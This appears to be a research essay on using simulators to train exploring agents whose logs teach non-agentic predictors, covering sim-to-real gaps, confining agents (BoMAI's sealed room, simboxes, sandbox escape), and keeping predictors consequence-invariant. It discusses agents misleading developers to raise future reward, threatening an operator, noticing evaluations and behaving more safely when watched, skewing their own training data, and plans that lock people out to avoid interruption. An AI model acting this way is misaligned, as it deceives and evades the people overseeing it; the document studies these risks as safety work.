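The agent trained in replicas did better on live sites than the one trained on live sites, which ended up worse than the starting model. One possible reason is that many useful tasks change stored data, as they do in WebArena, whose sites run on the researchers' own computers. In a replica, an agent can log in, buy something and cancel the order repeatedly, and a program can reset the site in about seven seconds. In WebHarbor's tests, the replica-trained agent's advantage over the live-trained agent was largest on tasks that required logging in.

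The comparison was not perfectly controlled. The two agents trained on different tasks and different numbers of sites, the live-trained agent's scores on live sites came from its own developers, and the team trained only one model. But the replica-trained agent was not trained on replicas of the 15 WebVoyager sites, so it can't have achieved its result there by memorising them.

In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on a replica of a website helps a model use the real site. They built replicas of Allrecipes, Apple, GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Training on recordings of an agent using these replicas raised another model's success rate on the four live sites from 73.4% to 83.4%. The baseline had trained only on a small amount of data from unrelated sites, so some of the improvement may have come from extra practice at using a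 browser. The replicas differed from the live sites in layout, advertisements, delays and changing content.

In the same project, the researchers built replicas of services that require a login, such as email and calendars, where agents could practise irreversible actions that the researchers did not allow on live websites. But each replica began with recordings of people using the real service, so the coding agent was imitating real interaction that a person had already carried out.

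All these scores are for agents, and a predictor trained in replicas might transfer differently. It can learn that adding a product to a basket raises the total by the product's price, but it cannot learn today's price. Someone can often supply such current data when the predictor is in use. The text predictor for WebShop, for example, became much more reliable when it started from real search results. Getting current data often takes little more than reading a page, which usually changes nothing on the site. But somebody may have to attempt a purchase to find out whether the bank will accept a card.

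### People

Developers who want an agent to practise customer service often have a language model play the customer. Nobody knows rules for calculating what a person will say next, so the simulator is itself a model trained on human writing. An agent that practises with it learns how simulated customers behave, which may differ from how real ones do.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated customers with 451 paid participants on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps the customers of an airline and a shop. The same agent, GPT-5.2, was tested on the same 165 tasks throughout. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better when most of the general-purpose language models played the customer, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations.

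Simulated customers tended to give all the relevant details at once, while a real customer might just ask for help with a return. When something went wrong, the simulated customers complained less than people did and more often politely tried another approach. People also wrote short messages far more often, in 29% of their messages compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

Zhou and colleagues measure the similarity of each habit with a score from 0 to 100. If the habit occurs at rate M in the simulated customers and H in people, the score is

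200 · min(M, H) / (M + H).

For GPT-4o's short messages, this is 200 × 1/30, or about 7. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. The researchers average many such scores with measures of how well the simulated customers reproduced the agent's success rates and people's ratings of the conversations. The best simulated customer scored 76.0 on the resulting index, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

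More capable language models were not reliably better at playing customers. When GPT-5-mini was given a prompt describing how simulated customers differ from human ones, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that the error in results with simulated people varies with the task and the person, so developers can't correct it by subtracting a fixed amount. They grouped 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks by how often an agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, then compared each group's success rate with the agent's rate with real participants. In the United States, the two rates differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points, with errors in both directions. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs,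 but only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of the five.

Some of this difference is probably chance, because five runs are too few to measure a task's difficulty accurately. A task with a true success rate of 30% will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time. Chance is less likely to explain the difference between groups of participants, who did tasks from the same pool. The average error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% compared with 50.6%). In a test on all the shop tasks, changing only the model that simulated the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

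Even a simulator's definition of success can be wrong. τ-bench uses a program to check whether the agent left the shop's or airline's database in the expected state. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. A predictor trained on the program's results would be poor at predicting whether customers are satisfied.

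The participants in both studies were playing roles, and a traveller who has really missed a flight may behave differently from them. A model that predicts customers' behaviour would therefore need records of real conversations with the kinds of customers it will be asked about. Zhou and colleagues suggest using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and testing it with different people and tasks. Human staff could conduct these conversations, so collecting the data doesn't require an autonomous agent. But staff may respond to things that a transcript leaves out, such as a customer's tone of voice, and that would confound the records just as the operator's knowledge of rubber feet did.

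### Laws that nobody has discovered

Yang points out that scientific simulators often disagree with experiments because they leave out real effects. If the missing effect is a law that nobody has discovered, acting in the simulator can't reveal it, because the results contain no information about the world beyond what is in the code.

Physicists at the time generally assumed that the laws of nature were the same in a mirror. This assumption can be tested with spinning radioactive nuclei that emit electrons. In a mirror parallel to the spin axis, the nucleus spins the opposite way, but an electron leaving along the axis still travels in the same direction. If more electrons left from one end of the axis, the mirror image would show more leaving from the opposite end relative to the spin. A mirror-symmetric law therefore requires equal numbers at both ends.

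The rate at which electrons leave at an angle θ to the direction of spin is proportional to

1 + *b* cos θ,

and mirror symmetry requires *b* = 0. Somebody writing a simulator in 1955 would have used that value. An agent could then have observed a million simulated decays and estimated *b* as 0, with a standard error of 0.002. A hundred million decays would have reduced the error to 0.0002, around the same wrong value.

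In 1956, the physicists Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang examined the existing experiments and realised that none had tested mirror symmetry in this type of decay. Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues then cooled radioactive cobalt to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, so that a magnetic field could line up the spins of its nuclei. They counted the electrons and found that more left in the direction opposite to the spin, which meant that *b* was negative and the accepted law was wrong.

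A system like the Scientist AI could in principle have contributed to this discovery without acting. If its prior had included theories without mirror symmetry, the existing data would not have ruled them out, and it could have reported that *b* was uncertain. A simulator could also have calculated what each theory predicted for cobalt, so that physicists would have known what to measure. But somebody still had to cool the cobalt and count the electrons. Randomizing *b* in the simulator would not have replaced that measurement, and few people would have thought of varying *b* before Lee and Yang's paper.

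The table compares the subjects discussed here. Its gaps are measured in different ways, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Domain | Are the rules known and cheap to compute? | Measured gap | Real data still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Largely, except for unusual ground and some motor behaviour | Policies trained in minutes work on real robots; for walking combined with handling, 43.3% success with simulated training data and 46.7% with real data | Measurements of the motors, and some walking on unfamiliar ground |
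| Touch and cloth | Only roughly | About 90% real success on an easy cloth task but 40% at diagonal folding; no controlled study of randomized touch | Recordings of the particular materials |
| Software | Yes for a program that developers can copy; no for its live data and other users | Agents score 4.4 to 18.8 points higher on replicas than on live sites, partly because live tasks go out of date | Current content, recordings of services with private code, and some real transactions |
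| People | No | 63.6% agent success with people, and up to 77.8% with simulated customers | Conversations with the groups of people concerned |
| Undiscovered laws | No | Unknown until somebody does the experiment | New experiments |

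## Whether the simulator confines the agent during training

However much a simulator can teach an agent, the pipeline is safe only if the agent's actions stay inside it. Let *s* be the simulator's state, *a* the agent's action, *o* its observation and *r* its reward. Confinement means that these equations cover everything that the agent does and everything that happens to it:

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, random numbers)

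o_{t+1} = g(s_{t+1})

r_{t+1} = R(s_{t+1})

The action affects nothing but the simulator's state, and the observation and reward depend on nothing else. The agent can learn about the outside world only what programmers built into f, g and R beforehand. As a causal diagram, the permitted path is a loop:

```
action → simulator state → observation and reward → next action
```

The following paths must be absent:

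```
action → hardware, network or people → outside world
outside world → observation
outside world → reward
```

The agent can still affect the world through people, because somebody has to train a predictor on its log and use it. But developers can stop those effects from changing the agent's reward. Suppose an agent gets reward for cups that stay upright, and the developers read its log every evening and correct the simulator. If the log leads them to lower the friction, more cups will slide instead of tipping, and the agent will get more reward the next day. An agent that cares about the next day's reward therefore has a reason to mislead the developers. They can remove that reason by starting a new agent after each correction, provided each agent cares only about its own reward.

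### A boxed agent with short-lived goals

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) studies an idealised agent that can affect the outside world only through a human operator. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with the operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent gets no reward for any remaining steps.

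BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise only the current episode's total reward. The operator cannot carry anything outside until that total is fixed, so power over the outside world is useless to the agent.

But BoMAI has to learn how its rewards arise, and it could learn the wrong explanation. In one model, the reward is the number the operator types. In another, it is the number in a memory cell after the operator has left, which somebody outside might alter. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, both models fit every past reward. An agent that plans with the memory-cell model has a reason to trick the operator into arranging the tampering. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram does not by itself guarantee a well-behaved agent.

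The proposed solution is a prior that favours models needing little memory during an episode. Each model is a program that reads actions and outputs observations and rewards. It has ℓ memory cells during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes, and its prior probability is proportional to β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1. Because the room is sealed, an accurate program can simulate the outside world after the episode ends. The memory-cell program has to compute outside events during the episode, because the reward it outputs depends on them. If that takes 20 extra cells and β is one half, its prior probability is about a million times lower than the accurate program's. Experience doesn't change this ratio as long as both programs predict equally well.

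Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events that the episode's actions cause. BoMAI always plans with the model that is currently most probable, and the theorem is

lim_{β→0} P(from some episode on, BoMAI always plans with a benign model) = 1.

Developers can make the probability of eventual safety as close to 1 as they like by choosing a small enough β. The theorem doesn't establish how many episodes this takes. For the period before the agent becomes safe, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that, long before the agent knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, it will learn that opening the door ends its rewards.

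#### What the theorem assumes

The programs that BoMAI considers have to include the true environment. BoMAI would therefore have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives to it, so nobody could run it.

The proof also assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. Without this assumption, the memory-cell model could remain the most probable. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues compared successful programs for simulated control tasks. The widest layer of the neural network had 8 units for a pendulum whose state takes 3 numbers to describe, and 1,600 for a difficult walking task whose state takes 24. But an easier walking task, also with 24 numbers, needed only 400, so the width also reflects difficulty. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, the 2021 version of the paper, also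 counts a program's internal states as memory, since doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding a cell.

Finally, no information may leave the room while the door is closed. The proposed room is a glass box inside layers of near-vacuum and concrete, with a Faraday cage to block radio signals. The operator types by interrupting laser beams, and a rise in pressure in either vacuum sets off explosives. Cohen and colleagues think a large company could afford such a room.

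The room is essential to the result. The 2021 paper describes a variant that earns reward when its text helps the operator make accurate predictions. Without the room, that agent would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with someone better at predicting.

Even if every assumption holds, the theorem shows only that the agent has no incentive to influence the outside world. The agent could still influence it through the operator, who remembers the agent's text after leaving, and the agent's reward favours convincing text whether or not it is correct. BoMAI could also threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can prevent the harm by doing nothing after leaving.

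#### Applying it to the exploring agent

A simulator can replace the room, and often the operator too, because a program can compute the reward. It can also replace the human mentor, who explores on BoMAI's behalf because BoMAI's own experiments might be dangerous. The probability that the mentor chooses the action rises with the expected information gain. In a simulator, the agent can explore on its own because accidents such as a spilled cup do no harm.

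Reading the log corresponds to opening the door, so the agent's rewards must be final before anybody reads it. This rules out some natural rewards for exploration. If an agent is rewarded for how much the predictor improves after training on its log, its reward depends on what happens to the log later. Plan2Explore's disagreement reward avoids this problem if the agent optimizes only the current episode's reward and developers update the networks only between episodes.

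The theorem does not cover an ordinary neural network trained in short episodes. Such training rewards nothing that happens after an episode, but that doesn't prove that the network has no goals beyond the episode.

### Raising agents in a closed world

In 2022, Jacob Cannell proposed on LessWrong that developers raise and test human-level AI in closed simulated worlds, which he calls simboxes. The agents would grow up among other intelligent characters in a world without computers or anything else that might suggest a simulation. If a test needed something like advanced technology, the world would have magic instead. Developers would shut the world down, examine how the agents had treated the other characters, and try again with new agents in a richer world.

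Cannell meant to train a final version of a successful design and release it. The pipeline examined here discards the agent, so it doesn't need evidence that the agent is trustworthy. But its simulated world must resemble the real one, because a predictor trained on Cannell's logs would learn to predict a world with magic in it.

#### The cost of a closed world

A critic objected that developers could not train these agents on the internet, because it is full of information about people, machine learning and simulations. The developers would have to generate all the training data inside the simulator, which might be more like simulating a civilisation than a single agent.

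Cannell replied that running the agents accounts for nearly all the cost, and that the same agent costs no more to run in a historical or fantasy world than in a modern one. If a laboratory needs N training runs to find a good design, it can do them all in simboxes and add one run for the version it releases. He estimated that the added run would take about 10²⁵ operations (10¹⁶ a second for 30 years of experience) and cost less than $10 million.

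This reply assumes that agents can become intelligent mainly by acting, as DeepMind's game-playing programs did. But the most capable systems of 2026 learned first from enormous amounts of human text, so an exploring agent built from one of them already contains much information about our world when it enters the simulator.

According to a review of the proposal on the blog Bayesian Investor, a small village may be enough to expose an agent that behaves like a psychopath, but testing how it treats outsiders requires a larger society. Cannell replied that large populations take little extra compute because agents can share most of their parameters. A commenter on the review added that the other characters must be humanlike for the test to mean much. Language models could now play them, but they might reveal in conversation the modern knowledge that the simbox is meant to exclude.

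#### Whether the agent notices

Some participants in the debate expected an advanced AI to recognise a simulation easily, for example because the stock markets looked wrong or because the AI couldn't explain its own origin. Bayesian Investor finds this far-fetched, since people who have never seen real markets can't tell them from fake ones. The reviewer takes it more seriously that an agent might try to build a planet-sized computer, which the simulator can't support. Cannell would avoid this by giving the simulated world laws of physics under which computers don't work.

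Recent tests concern language models, which already know what a simulation is. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents looking after a simulated crew worked out that they were in a simulation from clues such as equipment readings of zero and the names of sensors. After the researchers corrected these details, the agents stopped saying in their reports that their surroundings were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that most models tested considered, in most runs, whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. But according to *SayDo* (2026), models controlling simulated robots rarely mentioned the simulation, even though the images were not photorealistic. A model may notice that it is in a simulation without mentioning it.

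A model's suspicion that it is being tested can spoil the kind of test Cannell wants. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected an evaluation and 39% of the others. More realistic tests reduce this suspicion. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's real conversations with simulated ones and with traditional hand-written tests. Signs that the model recognised an evaluation were at most 2.6 times as common in the simulated conversations as in the real ones, and generally much more common in the hand-written tests.

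Whether the agent notices that it is in a simulator matters less for the pipeline. If the forbidden paths are absent, an agent that knows still can't affect anything outside, and the predictor learns how the environment responds, whatever the agent believes. The agent's knowledge becomes dangerous if a path is open and the agent has a goal that would lead it to look for one. Developers should therefore not rely on the agent's ignorance to confine it.

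### Realism gives the agent useful knowledge

Bayesian Investor's main worry about design is that a simulator realistic enough to test an agent's values might also help it escape. The blogger is fairly confident that researchers can prevent escapes if that is their top priority, and moderately worried if they trade it off against other goals. Cannell doubts that testing values needs more realism than developing intelligence does. He would also allow some knowledge of our world into the simulator but filter out anything modern.

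The pipeline can't filter so strictly, because the predictor has to be useful in the modern world. The log records the agent's own experience, so the agent had access to any fact about the world that the predictor could learn from it. If the simulated cups have realistic friction, the agent can learn how real cups behave. A predictor meant to answer questions about banks and computer networks needs logs from which an agent could learn to operate them.

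Developers can weaken this link with domain randomization, which keeps the agent from learning which friction coefficient matches the kitchen. After deleting the agent, they can give the predictor a measurement of the real table. This hides facts about the kitchen from the agent, but the agent would still learn the skills to adapt to it after a few pushes.

Developers could also divide the work among several agents, each with access to only one part of the simulator, and train the predictor on all their logs. No single agent would then have all the knowledge in the predictor. This wouldn't work well for tasks that combine several parts of the simulator, such as using a computer to control a robot, because none of the logs would show how the parts interact.

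### A physics engine, a game and a networked computer

A physics engine is the easiest of these environments to confine an agent in. The agent sends it a short list of numbers, such as the forces on twelve joints, and receives numbers or images in return. The engine runs on a real computer, but this narrow interface gives the agent few ways to reach the rest of the machine. An agent that exploits a fault in the simulated physics spoils the data but stays inside the simulator. Any skill it learns at controlling a robot may work in reality, but only if it has a robot to control. It also learns nothing about people or computers from a simulator that contains only cups and tables.

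In a single-player game such as Doom, the agent can only press keys, and most of what it learns is useless elsewhere. In an online game with human players, the agent can influence people before the episode ends, and their reactions can affect its reward, so the feedback loop includes the outside world. The agent might also learn to persuade or deceive, and those skills are useful outside the game too.

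On a networked computer, the agent's commands actually run. When the agent deletes a file in a container (a closed-off part of a computer's system), it removes real data from the disk. The deletion counts as simulated only because nobody needs the file. The agent's skills also transfer almost perfectly, since the same command works on any similar machine.

Confinement here is a security property. It depends on the isolation software having no exploitable flaws, and on nobody having left a password or network connection within the agent's reach. It must also withstand every sequence of commands the agent might find, including unusual ones. Developers have no reason to assume it will hold, since even the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a security incident in July 2026.

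Exploration makes an agent harder to confine. An agent like Plan2Explore seeks out unfamiliar results, and an internet connection left open by mistake would provide many of them. A reward meant to produce varied data could therefore lead the agent towards a gap in its confinement, even if escaping is not its goal.

One remedy is to have a model like Qwen-AgentWorld predict the computer's responses instead of running the agent's commands, so that a dangerous command produces only more text. This makes a software environment almost as easy to confine as a physics engine, provided that the program running the model treats the agent's output purely as text. But training such a model requires results from real computers, and the model will be least reliable for commands that were considered too dangerous to run on them.

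## Whether the deployed predictor stays non-agentic

Confinement protects people only while the exploring agent exists. Once the developers delete that agent and deploy the predictor, safety depends on what the predictor's training rewarded and on what its users connect it to. LawZero's requirement of consequence invariance covers the training but doesn't restrict what users do afterwards.

### What consequence invariance requires

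In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that rewards or penalises a predictor for the results of releasing its answers. The ban applies to the loss, the network's updates and the choice of which saved version to keep, and it covers results the system predicts as well as those that occur. Developers may still train the predictor to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers.

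Rewarding accuracy alone would not be enough to keep the predictor non-agentic, because some predictions are self-fulfilling. Suppose a marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. Its chance of moving right equals the probability the predictor outputs, as long as that is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every output in that range is correct. The predictor could output 3/4 whenever the marker is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above. The marker would then drift to 10 and stay near it, and checking the predictions would reveal no errors.

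Bengio and colleagues use an example like this to explain their formal definition. They consider every way σ of swapping possible futures that leaves the past alone and exchanges only futures the prior treats as equally likely. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if its answers are the same after any such swap:

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

For the marker, one such swap exchanges left and right, and the condition becomes Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z), where z is the marker's position. The predictor must therefore announce a probability of 1/2 for right at z = 0. The predictor that steers towards 10 fails because it announces 3/4 there. A predictor that steers towards 0 passes, because exchanging left and right does not move 0. The definition therefore detects a preference only if some swap exchanges the preferred future for a different one.

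The exact Bayesian posterior satisfies the condition. A half-trained network almost certainly doesn't, so the 2026 paper applies the condition to the training process instead. The paper doesn't settle exactly how the formal condition relates to the plain rule about training signals, and it acknowledges that testing a system's behaviour could hardly certify that either is met.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses a similar property called consequence-blindness, in which a predictor ignores the influence of its own predictions. The paper leaves open whether realistic training would favour such predictors, and describes controlling how a model learns to reason about its own influence as extremely difficult. Developers can check in their code that the bad signal has been removed from training, but that check doesn't show whether the resulting network has the property.

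One advantage of the predictor in this pipeline is that it predicts what follows a given action, so its forecasts can stay correct even if they change which action someone takes. A forecast that a push at 9 cm will tip the cup may persuade someone to push lower, but it stays correct about pushes at 9 cm. Forecasts about people are more easily self-fulfilling, since the person concerned may read the forecast and react to it.

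### LawZero's contrast with an agent trained in simulation

The 2025 paper on the Scientist AI first contrasts it with a reward-maximising agent. The agent changes the world to get more reward, while the Scientist AI changes only its own parameters, to fit a fixed set of data. But an agent confined to a simulator doesn't change the real world during training either, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it might still learn dangerous behaviour, such as tampering with its reward. They therefore list further differences. The Scientist AI receives no explicit reward, and it keeps many hypotheses instead of settling on one model or policy. It answers each query with no memory of earlier ones, and it answers questions of every kind, not only those about how to reach a goal.

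The exploring agent generally has none of these properties, but the predictor can have most of them if its developers choose. They can train it without rewards and erase its memory between queries, as long as each query includes the history it needs. They can also train several networks, or approximate a posterior, so that it keeps more than one hypothesis. It will still answer a narrower range of questions than the Scientist AI, because it learns only which observations follow which actions. How much of the contrast remains depends on how the developers build the predictor, and it varies considerably across four designs.

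### A fresh predictor trained on a frozen log

In the most cautious design, exploration ends before the predictor's training begins. The developers freeze the exploration log, start a new network from random weights and train it to predict the recorded observations. They choose between saved versions of the network using records held back from the same log. Nothing that happens after deployment can affect these steps, so the design satisfies the rule about training signals.

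Developers could still give the predictor a preference by accident. Suppose one push in five tips the cup, and they count every tipped cup twice in the loss because accidents matter more. The predictor then learns a tipping probability of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or one third, instead of 0.2. By LawZero's definition, it has acquired a preference. Developers can safely repeat all the records of one kind of push, whatever the outcome, because that doesn't change how often each outcome follows that kind of push.

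The agent's goals could also influence the predictor through the choice of records. The 2026 paper's argument requires that nobody has selected the data to make an honest predictor cause a particular effect. Bengio and colleagues think such data would be difficult to select and very unlikely to arise by accident, but their data don't come from a goal-directed agent. An exploring agent that understood its role and cared about what happened after its deletion could avoid certain actions to keep them out of the predictor's training data.

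The agent can't forge the results, however, because the simulator computes them. Random actions also limit what it can hide. If a program replaces 5% of the agent's pushes with pushes at random heights, chosen from ten options, a log of a million pushes will contain at least about 5,000 at each height, whatever the agent prefers. The agent could still avoid whole parts of the simulator, so the developers should also start some episodes in random states.

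### A predictor that shapes its own data

An agent like Plan2Explore goes where its predictive networks disagree, so the predictor's outputs help determine its future training data. This makes exploration efficient, but it also means the predictor could reduce its loss either by learning to predict difficult situations or by leading the agent away from them.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a learning algorithm takes the second way. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data that the algorithm itself causes. An incentive to cause such a shift is "hidden" if the algorithm behaves as though the incentive weren't there.

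In the simplest test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second stops varying in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a learner that always predicts 0 has an expected squared error of 2 per round. A learner that keeps predicting just over 0.5 for the first number raises its error on that number to about 1.25 but reduces its error on the second to zero, so its total error is only about 1.25.

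Ordinary gradient descent almost never learned this trick, because each update is based only on the current round. Krueger and colleagues also tried adding population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often did make the dishonest prediction, because a learner that has already silenced the second number has a low error when the program compares the learners, so the program copies it.

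A second test showed that the trick can appear without this kind of selection. An agent plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. The researchers trained the agent to maximize only the current reward, so it should always defect. Q-learning, a standard method, still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it mostly received 0 when it cooperated after cooperating and −0.5 when it defected after defecting. Cooperation looked at least as good as defection because the previous move, which the agent could not observe, influenced both the current move and the reward. The careful operator's recordings have the same confounding.

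Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the learners through several copies of the environment, so that one learner's manipulation would benefit the next learner. This worked in both tests, except that some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work in a larger simulation of a news recommender, where what the recommender showed readers changed their interests. Population-based training made this recommender more accurate but also made readers' interests change faster. The effect appeared only in recommenders that were already more than 60% accurate, which suggests that tests on weak systems can miss a problem that occurs in stronger ones.

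In this pipeline, then, ordinary training on the agent's latest records is unlikely to teach a predictor to steer the agent, but selection between predictors might. Suppose a laboratory runs twenty explorations, each with its own predictor, and keeps the predictor with the lowest loss on its own log. One predictor's networks make different predictions about rubber-footed cups, so its agent pushes hundreds of them near the tipping height, and its average loss is 0.4. Another's networks converge on the same predictions too early, so its agent pushes mostly smooth cups, and its loss is 0.05. The laboratory would choose the second predictor over the first, even though the second has learned less. Testing all twenty on the same records would remove the advantage of having an easier log.

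As long as exploration stays inside the simulator, a predictor that steers the agent damages only its own data. But in SimDist's last step, a real robot collects data by planning with the model, so the model's outputs determine what happens to real objects. In either case, the developers can freeze the combined log afterwards and train a fresh predictor on it. The log may still have gaps where the old predictor was overconfident, but the new predictor could not have influenced the data in it.

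### A predictor that shares weights with the agent

Training a predictor to handle text from random weights takes a lot of compute. Developers would rather start from a language model that already encodes what a bank or a web page is, and they may have built the exploring agent from the same model. LawZero rules out starting from a pretrained model for the Scientist AI. The 2025 paper warns that a model trained to imitate people may have absorbed something like human agency. The 2026 paper would allow a pretrained starting point only for experiments that compare the approaches.

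Copying the agent's own weights into the predictor carries the greatest risk, because they may still contain the agent's learned goals. But traits can also pass between models that share only a common origin. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning. In their experiment, as summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a "teacher" model receives a prompt saying, for example, that it is obsessed with cats. It then continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", without mentioning cats. Researchers fine-tune a "student" model on these numbers alone. Sometimes the student picks up the obsession and shows it even when nobody asks for its favourite animal, as in one answer that began "Purrfect!"

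A toy network shows how this could happen. Suppose the numbers a model writes depend on w₁ + 2w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are two of its weights, and its fondness for cats depends on w₂. The prompt affects the teacher in the same way as raising w₂ by 0.1, which shifts its numbers by 0.2. When gradient descent trains the student to match those numbers, it changes w₂ twice as much as w₁, raising w₁ by 0.04 and w₂ by 0.08. The student therefore acquires 80% of the teacher's fondness for cats without seeing any text about them. In a model with a different origin, fondness for cats might depend on a third weight that has no effect on the numbers, so the same training would leave that fondness unchanged.

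Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in Gemma-3-4B. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The paper tests open models because OpenAI doesn't reveal how its fine-tuning service works. If the explanation is right, developers could avoid much of the problem by training all of the predictor's weights.

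The student in these experiments also learned to write what the teacher wrote, whereas a predictor trained only on observations learns to match the simulator's output and takes the agent's actions only as inputs. If a physics engine computes the observations, there is little reason to expect them to carry the agent's traits to the predictor. The risk is greater when the simulator is a language model, such as one that plays customers or imitates a computer. The predictor learns to write the simulator's responses, so if both are built from the same base model, it might pick up the simulator's traits, even if the agent had no worrying ones.

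### A predictor with a planner attached

SimDist keeps a model that estimates reward and value as well as predicting what happens next. The reward and value estimates record what the simulated expert was trying to achieve. A planner picks the actions with the highest estimates, so the robot pursues the expert's goal in the real world, even though the expert no longer exists.

Deleting SimDist's reward and value parts leaves the predictor of consequences, but the robot's training task still shapes what that predictor represents. If that task never required detecting people, SimDist's compressed descriptions of its observations might leave them out. The remaining predictor has no preference about people, but in that case it couldn't be used to check whether a movement would hit one.

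A planner doesn't need the expert's goal, since its user can supply another. Bengio and colleagues explain in the 2025 paper that someone could easily turn even the Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next query. In the 2026 paper, they accept that a complete system may be agentic even if the predictor inside it is not. They place any agency in separate code that people can inspect, and use the predictor as a guardrail that rejects actions too likely to cause harm.

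Good predictions don't guarantee good plans, though. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) points out that a model can have a low prediction error while hardly responding to changes in the action. If a cup stays still in 95% of the recorded steps, a model that always predicts a motionless cup is right 95% of the time, but it can't help a planner choose between pushes. Training checks the model's predictions against the results of actions somebody took, whereas a planner compares actions nobody has taken yet. A person who asks the model which of two pushes is safer has the same problem, so developers should test how well it compares actions even if they never attach a planner.

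The table judges each design by LawZero's three pillars of agency.

| Design | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh predictor, frozen log | Answers questions about given actions | No signal from consequences, although gaps in the log may reflect the agent's goals | What the log shows, without the agent's skill at choosing actions |
| Predictor that steers exploration | Influences what the agent tries during training | Little under ordinary training; selection by each predictor's own log favours predictable data | Often more, because the agent seeks out what the predictor doesn't know |
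| Predictor that shares weights or a base model | The same answers, and possibly the ability to write actions too | May carry traits of the agent, the simulator or the people whose text trained the base model | The log and everything the base model knows |
| Predictor with reward, value or planner | Whatever the planner controls | An explicit goal | The log and, with a value part, some of the agent's experience of what works |

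The first two designs can share a log, so a developer can use one predictor to steer exploration and deploy another. Shared weights are harder to avoid, because the base model may supply most of the knowledge for language and software.

### Does calling it a prediction matter?

Critics of the Scientist AI object that how an output is labeled matters little if someone acts on it. A network that rates chess moves is a classifier, but if its owner always plays the top-rated move, the two together are a chess player, even though the network's weights haven't changed.

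A predictor doesn't become an agent in the most worrying sense just because people act on its answers. An agent chooses its outputs to bring something about, so they depend on how people will respond. Suppose an operator always does the opposite of what the screen recommends. An agent that wants the cup to stay upright would start recommending high pushes to get low ones, while an honest predictor would keep giving the same probabilities for both. This argument assumes that training has tied the answers to the evidence alone, and that people ask about the effects of particular actions.

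The argument that the predictor stays non-agentic is much weaker when people ask for plans. Suppose someone wants a robot to deliver three cups, and the system generates plans at random and returns one that it predicts will succeed. One plan in a thousand begins by locking the door so that nobody can interrupt. Each delivery succeeds with probability 0.99 behind a locked door and 0.1 otherwise. For a single delivery, about 1% of the successful plans lock the door, but for three deliveries about half of them do. The system therefore becomes more likely to return a plan that locks people out as the task gets harder, even though the predictor has no wish to avoid interruption.

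Bengio and colleagues recognise this danger. They write that sampling likely plans might mimic reward maximisation, and that a goal that is hard to reach within the safety rules could lead the system to exploit a loophole in them. They propose having another instance of the Scientist AI estimate each plan's harm before anyone uses it. That works only if the second instance can predict the harm, and a predictor trained on a simulator without people has no basis for predicting that a locked door would harm someone.

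### Agents inside the model

A second objection is that an accurate model of the world has to include agents, because people and their machines cause much of what happens. If a predictor can predict exactly what a skilled fraudster would write next, anyone who runs it can use it to commit fraud. Some critics also suggest that a simulated agent clever enough to suspect it exists only inside a prediction might try to influence whoever reads the result.

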